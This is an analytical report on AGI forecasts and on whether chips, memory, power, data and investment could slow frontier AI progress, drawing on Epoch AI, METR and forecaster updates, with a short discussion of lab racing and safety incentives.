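# Whether data, compute and money will delay AGI, and how the race to build it affects safety

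## What AGI forecasts say, what they need, and what is meant by a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies want to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are known as frontier labs because they train the most capable models of the day. Published estimates from researchers and professional forecasters of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to well past 2050.

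Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon assume that chips, data and money for AI will keep growing roughly as fast as they have in recent years. If one of these runs short, AGI may arrive later. Competition between labs is a second worry, because a company that wants to build AGI before its rivals has a reason to test less and release sooner.

### One name, several milestones

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the more demanding definitions. The system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote to the same survey instead requires the system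 to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill, and sets no limit on cost.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly works with narrower milestones. The first is the automated coder, which a lab has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar shift. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a secondhand source, gives Lifland's new median as mid-2030.

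In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November revision, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned to two later milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather do research with the AI alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its charts to mean top-expert-dominating AI.

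OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher model by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Source | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028. Lifland's: mid-2030, according to AI Productivity | Treatment of deliberate slowdowns unclear at the time |
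| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
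| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, on the demanding definition | Median 2050; a quarter of the probability falls before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | As above (also 80%) |
| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | AI researcher model | March 2028 | A company target, with no probability attached |

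The institute's superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and their dates are close to the experts'. The gap between 2027 and 2050 partly reflects a disagreement between optimists and pessimists, but the institute's own panel shows how much the answer also depends on the question. The same experts who put AGI at 2050 gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take humans eight hours, with an 80% success rate. FutureSearch, which charted several forecasters together, had to apply one definition of AGI to all of them and admitted that it fit some only loosely.

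The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The chance then reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures Project's forecast has a different condition. Until August, the group had left it unclear whether its dates allowed for political slowdowns, but it then decided to forecast what happens if nobody holds progress back. A joint pause by the labs would therefore not prove its 2027 forecast wrong, but a shortage of chips might.

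### Where the early dates come from

The simplest method that the AI Futures Project used in August 2026 extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. Uplift equals 1 when AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

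Estimates of the present uplift differ. An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of who volunteered. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast by a year, to May 2029. Doubling every ten months instead of five moves it to early 2030. The pace of growth therefore matters more than the starting point, and a shortage would slow that growth. The calculation doesn't include chips, data or money, and assumes that whatever drove the doubling will continue to drive it. The group's fuller model does track computing power, but it treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the dates slightly later.

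In November the forecast dates moved much closer, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main estimates, which are that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up came from the company's own use of AI. This is a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Lifland and colleagues concede that the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August models had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

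The estimate relies heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR accepts, in Infobae's summary, that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam raises the same problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam finds that it handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than the forecasts imply, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures of that quality, so the two analyses partly describe different companies.

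The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates later during 2025 and pulled them back in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. The early dates are probably best read as projections of present trends. Whether those trends can last is a separate question that is easier to check.

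### What goes into a more capable model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks down its growth. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year as hardware has improved, and spending on that hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs.

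Better algorithms also cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to roughly a third each year, and some estimates of the reduction are larger. This has the same effect as owning more chips, so researchers multiply all three rates to get the growth in effective compute. That growth is about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

If spending on hardware stopped growing, growth in effective compute would slow considerably but continue. The yearly factor would drop from about 11 to 4.5, so a thousandfold gain would take about four and a half years instead of just under three.

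The sum is too kind in one respect, because it lets algorithms improve at the old rate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Ten times the labour, human or artificial, gives only about 3.5 times the progress with the same chips. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that accounting for this purchase cuts AI's own share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Both claims can be true because compute for experiments is separate from compute for training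 the finished model.

Inference is the running of a trained model to answer users or do tasks. It used to matter mainly as an operating cost, but now it also makes models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Inference is also getting cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if compute costs fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They caution that more advanced systems may need far more compute per job, which would offset the saving.

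Data is the material a model learns from. For language models it is largely human writing, which developers count in tokens, chunks of text that are often part of a word. Models can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try tasks and training adjusts them according to a score. Synthetic data is data that models or simulations produce. The money for all of this comes from customers or from investors who expect customers later.

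How fast the inputs grow is more certain than how much capability they produce. Scaling laws are curves, fitted to past results, that relate a model's performance to its compute. They have predicted well over limited ranges, but simple versions sometimes break down. If each step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, then tenfold growth every year produces only one step a year, and any fall in the growth rate immediately slows progress.

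### What a bottleneck can do

An input binds when developers would do more if they had more of it, and extra amounts of the other inputs would help little. A binding input can end progress only if its supply cannot grow and nothing can replace it. More often it slows progress, as flat spending does in the sum above, or shifts demand onto another input. If good human text runs short, for example, a lab can have its models practise in simulations and train on the results. Genewein and colleagues think this may get past the data problem fairly smoothly, but the practice takes computing power, so a shortage of text increases demand for chips. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict that an input will run out and still be wrong about how that will affect AI.

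How much a shortage changes an AGI forecast depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A two-year shortage that begins in 2028 cannot delay AGI that arrives in 2027, but it could push a 2029 arrival into the 2030s. It would barely change a median forecast of 2050. METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but, as Infobae reports, it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and was not confident in the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that, through 2030, progress slows or levels off for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up sharply because AI helps with the research.

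### Races and safety

A race is a competition in which arriving first is worth more than arriving later, so each side gains from speed. Plenty of competition is not a race. For example, the second bakery in a town can do as well as the first. In AI, being early might bring customers, investors, military advantage or influence over how the technology turns out.

A safety incentive is anything that gives a developer a self-interested reason to be careful: liability in court, customers who leave after an accident, a regulator that can block a release, or the developer's own exposure to a catastrophe. Safety effort is what the developer does in response, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or delaying training until safeguards work. In a race, a careful developer bears the disadvantage of delay, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. A company may therefore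 hurry even if everyone in it wants to be careful. Racing doesn't always lead to this, because a lab can lose its lead after an accident and buyers may prefer a product they trust.

It is hard to judge from outside how much pressure a company feels to race, as Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 shows. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that the company was speeding up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details would show others how to go faster. A firm could withhold such details because it was racing, or because it feared the race and did not want to intensify it. McCandlish also mentions ordinary commercial secrecy.

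This report asks whether data, compute or money will limit progress towards AGI before the forecast dates, and whether competition reduces safety effort. Both questions are hard to answer in general terms, but easier where someone has published a figure or promise that events can contradict, or a model whose assumptions can be inspected. On the inputs, the evidence includes a forecast of the training runs of 2030 by the research group Epoch AI, others' predictions that human text would run out, a shortage of memory and packaging for AI chips, and the accounts Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. A model of slower compute growth helps to estimate how many years of delay such shortages would cause. On competition, the evidence includes formal models, an experiment, and the labs' own conduct, including safety commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote, training that OpenAI paused,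 and the White House Accord of September 2026. The real-world cases come mostly from American companies that publish a good deal about themselves, so they would not include a lab that quietly dropped a test.

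## Epoch AI's forecast of training runs in 2030: power, construction time and growth in compute

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined whether that growth could physically continue. It concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

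The forecast covers four possible limits: electric power, chips, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a training run). For each, the researchers estimated what would be available in 2030 and converted it into FLOP. The tightest limit determines the largest possible run. They gave the uncertain quantities low, middle and high values, and linked those that tend to move together, such as chip production and power supply. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

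| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Delays on current hardware, with larger batches | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The headline figure is in the middle of the range for power, and the bottom of that range, 2e28 FLOP, is a tenth as large. A limit of 2e28 FLOP would stop fourfold yearly growth in about 2028, which is still later than the 2027 dates that Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher.

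### Power

To estimate a run's power needs, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A 2e29 run is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030 and simpler number formats to double the efficiency again. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so power has to rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

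US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would raise that to around 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

The margin between the demand of 6 GW and the expected supply of 8 GW is small, and it depends heavily on longer training runs. If runs stay at Llama's 72 days, the same calculation gives a demand of 17 GW, about twice the expected supply.

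A 6 GW training run would also need more power than Epoch AI expected any single campus to have by 2030, so it would have to be split across several. Each site can process part of a batch of text, and the sites can then combine their results. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States, each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP. The connections would also have to carry a lot of data, but Epoch AI thought that adding fibre would cost little compared with the chips. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. In remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the model's chief system architect, explains that OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute.

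### Chips and data

The same run would use 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents for six months. Since one lab might get a fifth of world output, the industry would need to make around 100 million. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited mainly by memory and packaging. Its middle estimate of production would be enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP.

Data had the widest range. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to spending training compute well, a model should see 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

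training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters².

A training run of 2e29 FLOP implies a model with about 41 trillion parameters, trained on about 820 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text. The forecast makes up the difference with images and video, whose value for training is uncertain, and does not count synthetic data.

### The latency wall

Latency is the time that must pass before the result of one calculation is ready for the next. A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. During training, a batch passes forwards through all the layers and then backwards, which shows how to adjust the parameters. Only after the adjustment can the next batch start. Extra chips can divide up the work within a layer, but layer 50 still has to wait for layer 49. Every run therefore has a minimum length:

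minimum time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches.

Epoch AI calculated the delay per layer from measurements on existing chips. A standard layer has four matrix multiplications in sequence, and each batch passes through the layer twice, for a total of eight multiplications. Starting each one takes about 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips of a server takes another 9.2. At 13.7 microseconds each, the eight multiplications delay each batch by about 110 microseconds per layer.

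Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but past a "critical batch size", additional text barely improves each adjustment and the extra computing is largely wasted. The researchers assumed 60 million tokens per batch, the rumoured figure for GPT-4. They also assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters.

With the delay rounded up to 120 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, it needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for roughly 850 layers. The training run would take 6e31 FLOP. Doubling the parameters multiplies the minimum training time by about 2.5, because a larger model has more layers and also needs more batches.

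This case is optimistic because a run of that size would have to spread each multiplication over many servers, and signals travel more slowly between servers than within them. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, the delay per layer rises to 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7e30 FLOP. If the critical batch size grows with the model, as some theory suggests, the limit rises again. The final range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP accounts for these uncertainties.

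Even the lower end of the latency limit is 15 times the size of the forecast run. By the same formula, a 2e29 run needs at least six days if latency is 120 microseconds per layer, or three weeks if it is 400 microseconds. Latency therefore looks irrelevant to AI in 2030, though it could matter a few years later if growth continued. Engineers would then have to connect chips more directly, put more of them in each server, or design models with fewer layers.

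### Later estimates, and when the run would arrive

The newer estimates of power demand are mostly higher. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) expect the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4–16 GW. They expect the length of runs to grow by only 10–20% a year, compared with 26–50% in the past, because AI methods improve so fast that a lab loses by tying up its chips for most of a year. More of the growth in compute would then have to come from larger clusters, which draw more power. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

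Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts a training run of about 1e29 FLOP that uses 10 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the growth of AI supercomputers and projected a similar machine, with two million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 GW. These estimates extend much the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

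Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5e26 FLOP to train, about three times what fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 would have given. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. The number of years needed to reach that size is ln(400) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth per year | Years from July 2025 | Arrival of a 2e29 run |
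|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3.7 | Early 2029 |
| 4x | 4.3 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5x | 6.5 | Early 2032 |

The slowest growth rate in the table matters because the world's total stock of AI computing power grows at about that rate. *AI in 2030* puts the stock's growth at 2.3 times a year, while the largest training runs grow four to five times a year. Runs can outgrow the stock for a while, since the largest used only about 2.5% of it in 2025, but that share nearly doubles every year. The 2024 forecast assumed that one run could take at most about 26% of the supply in a typical case. At these growth rates, the largest run would reach that share between late 2028 and late 2029. After that, training compute could grow only about as fast as the stock of chips, unless runs became longer or one company gained a larger share.

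### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new number in the GPT series until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Continuing that trend would have required about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out months earlier.

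Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift in compute from pretraining towards post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training improves its behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning. Labs used to spend about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training much more valuable. With these methods, a lab could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As a rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match what previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

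OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more experiments and more suitable training problems. It was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been better at coding, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from around $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

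In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, yet they were far more capable. A forecaster who predicted capability from training compute alone would have expected too little progress. Epoch AI expected the old growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further increases would be expensive. That is plausible, but the episode makes 2e29 FLOP a weaker test of progress, since labs might fail to reach it either because they ran short of power or because they found a better use for their chips.

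### Longer waits for larger investments

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argue that growth in compute will slow even if every physical limit is overcome. Nobody knows how profitable a much larger model will be, so investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before investing more. Each step takes longer than the last because larger investments require things that take longer to build.

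| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

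Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that pace continued, OpenAI's compute would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it to reach that size roughly five years later, in about 2035.

The argument for a delay is more convincing than the date it gives. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each explains only about two of the five years of delay. The rest comes from the delays accumulating, presumably because each round of investment waits for the previous round's results. In their caveats, Edelman and Ho also use eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and consider four months plausible. They concede that investors might learn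 to judge a model's value before its release, and that builders can shorten the waits. xAI, for example, completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Their argument applies to a lab's total compute. A lab can keep its largest training run growing for another year or two by giving it a larger share, but this leaves less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

By late 2026, construction was somewhat faster than the times in the table. The largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. That is slower than the fourfold growth of training runs, but it shows no sign yet of the predicted slowdown. The longest wait in the table, for a new chip factory,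 has not yet been tested at the scale Edelman and Ho have in mind.

### What happened to power in 2026

As of November 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

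The power used by a single training run must grow about 2.5-fold a year to rise from Llama's 27 MW in 2024 to 6 GW in 2030. On that schedule, a run needs a little over 200 MW by November 2026, and the New Carlisle data centre has around five times as much. This comparison overstates the power available for one run, because a data centre can also serve customers and run experiments, but any lab that controls such a site has enough power to keep to the schedule.

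The later part of the schedule is harder to meet. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's 2024 conversion equates 5 GW over 300 days with 2e29 FLOP, so Fairwater could supply about half that in the same time, and only with chips as efficient as those expected in 2030. The five largest planned sites add up to 9.1 GW of computing equipment, but they serve different companies. One lab would have to combine several sites to reach 2e29 FLOP. OpenAI may be able to do this, since Stargate has about 7 GW of planned capacity across its locations, according to trade press reports cited by Quartz (2026).

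Politics could still interrupt these plans. In Texas, companies had asked to connect 474 GW of large new loads to the grid, more than five times its record demand. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and that the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of the requests. Many of the requests were speculative, and the state's chief utility regulator had said in June that much of the load would never arrive.

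ERCOT could stop only grid connections of 75 MW or more, which left out data centres with their own power plants. In September Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to withhold permits too, including those for on-site generation (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. Its first permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, 2026).

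Construction already under way continued. By September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around the start of November. A few months without permits would have little effect on a forecast for 2030, but a longer stop might change it. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, and legislators have filed several bills to restrict data centres, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports.

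Opposition extends well beyond Texas. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* cites one count in which local resistance and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. More than ten other states were considering similar measures. Developers can move a project to another state with some delay, but they have fewer places to go if many states act at once.

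A company that builds its own power plant can avoid relying on the grid, but it still needs permits and may face public opposition. Builders can finish a gas plant in under two years, whereas a long-distance transmission line typically takes about ten. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that paying for gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 as computing got cheaper. For a company already spending tens of billions on chips, paying extra to get power early is an easy decision, provided it can get turbines, gas and permits.

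Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that power would run short first and chips second, but in the spring of 2026 the order looked reversed. Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Hindustan Times that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. Five of the largest buyers of AI hardware had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while their suppliers had raised theirs by only 50%. TSMC, which makes most of the leading chips, needs two to three years to build a factory, and hardware makers fear being left with idle factories if demand falls.

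## The shortage of memory and packaging for AI chips, 2024–2026

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is several chips joined together. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that carries data between them over short, dense connections. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough of these connections into the space, so the leading chips depend on an advanced process that TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

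Very few companies can make these parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and controls essentially all CoWoS packaging. HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most AI chips and compete for these parts.

TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. A missing part therefore delays a chip by months at most, but adding capacity to make more parts takes years. Park Joon-deok, who heads DRAM marketing at SK hynix, expects memory shortages through 2030 because factories take a long time to set up and the manufacturing is intricate, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*. New factories may also add less supply than buyers hope. SK hynix's managers told investors in October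 that HBM takes more resources to produce than ordinary memory, and that finer manufacturing no longer raises output as it used to, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging ran short first. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), dates that shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC eased it by expanding its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

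Memory then became the tighter limit, partly because each chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the older H200 carries 141, so the same supply of memory equips about half as many of the new chips. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using almost all of it. The market tightened less than this jump suggests, because Chinese customers, who had stockpiled HBM in late 2024, dropped out when new American export controls took effect. Still, the shortage became so severe that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

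By the spring of 2026 all three memory makers had sold most of that year's HBM. In the autumn Samsung said that its 2027 supply was sold out too, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Other parts were also running short, so HBM does not explain every shortage of computing power. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, need many more ordinary processors (CPUs) than chatbots do to coordinate their work. Hindustan Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of one CPU for every AI processor in agent systems, compared with one for every 12 in chatbot systems. According to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that memory, server assembly, data-centre capacity and "some random component" had each held the company back at different times.

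### Why the designers could buy more logic but not more memory

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part the four designers used in 2025, and how much each part added to the cost of their chips.

| Part | Main makers | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 12% | 14% | 13% |
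| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | 19% | 15% |

The calculation for the shares of supply is simple in outline:

share of supply = chips produced × amount of the part in each chip ÷ world supply of the part.

Companies publish few of these numbers, so Epoch AI inferred chip production from revenue and estimated prices, then adjusted for faulty parts, unsold stock and the weeks between making a part and shipping the chip. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so that figure comes from industry analysts. The HBM total, measured in dollars, relies on Micron's estimates of the size of the market. To allow for the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values. It reports around a 5% chance that the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible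 and so gives a rough idea of the error. An error of that size could not account for the gap between 12% and 90%.

The rise in memory's share of the cost is less certain. Epoch AI gives a range of 48–56% for early 2024 and 60–67% for late 2025 if only the cost of memory is uncertain. If the other costs are also wrong in the opposite direction, the ranges widen and overlap. The rise in total spending on components is clearer, from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of it.

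Sold-out order books are the evidence that HBM and CoWoS packaging are scarce. AI chip designers' 90% share doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because almost nobody else buys either product, so the designers would take most of the supply even in a glut. But the share does mean that they have almost no other customers to outbid. If they bought every remaining unit of HBM and packaging, they could make only about 11% more chips of the same kind. They could in principle expand their supply of logic eightfold by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. However much they are willing to pay for logic, though, AI chip production can grow only about as fast as the supply of HBM and packaging. Their room to expand in logic will also shrink as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and take a larger share of its capacity.

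The industry is getting around the memory limit in two ways. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, so memory makers can shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which raises prices for consumers. Altman guessed that DRAM prices had risen five- to sevenfold, and the research firm IDC expected PC shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026. Designers can also use less memory in each chip. Some of SK hynix's customers plan to use stacks of eight layers instead of 12, which lets them build more chips from the same supply, and denser layers make up for much of the lost capacity.

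Supply has kept growing fast, but demand has grown even faster. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise 61%, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, and then 43%, to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Both rates fall within the 30–100% a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, so the shortage is no reason to lower its forecast for 2030.

### What the labs gave up

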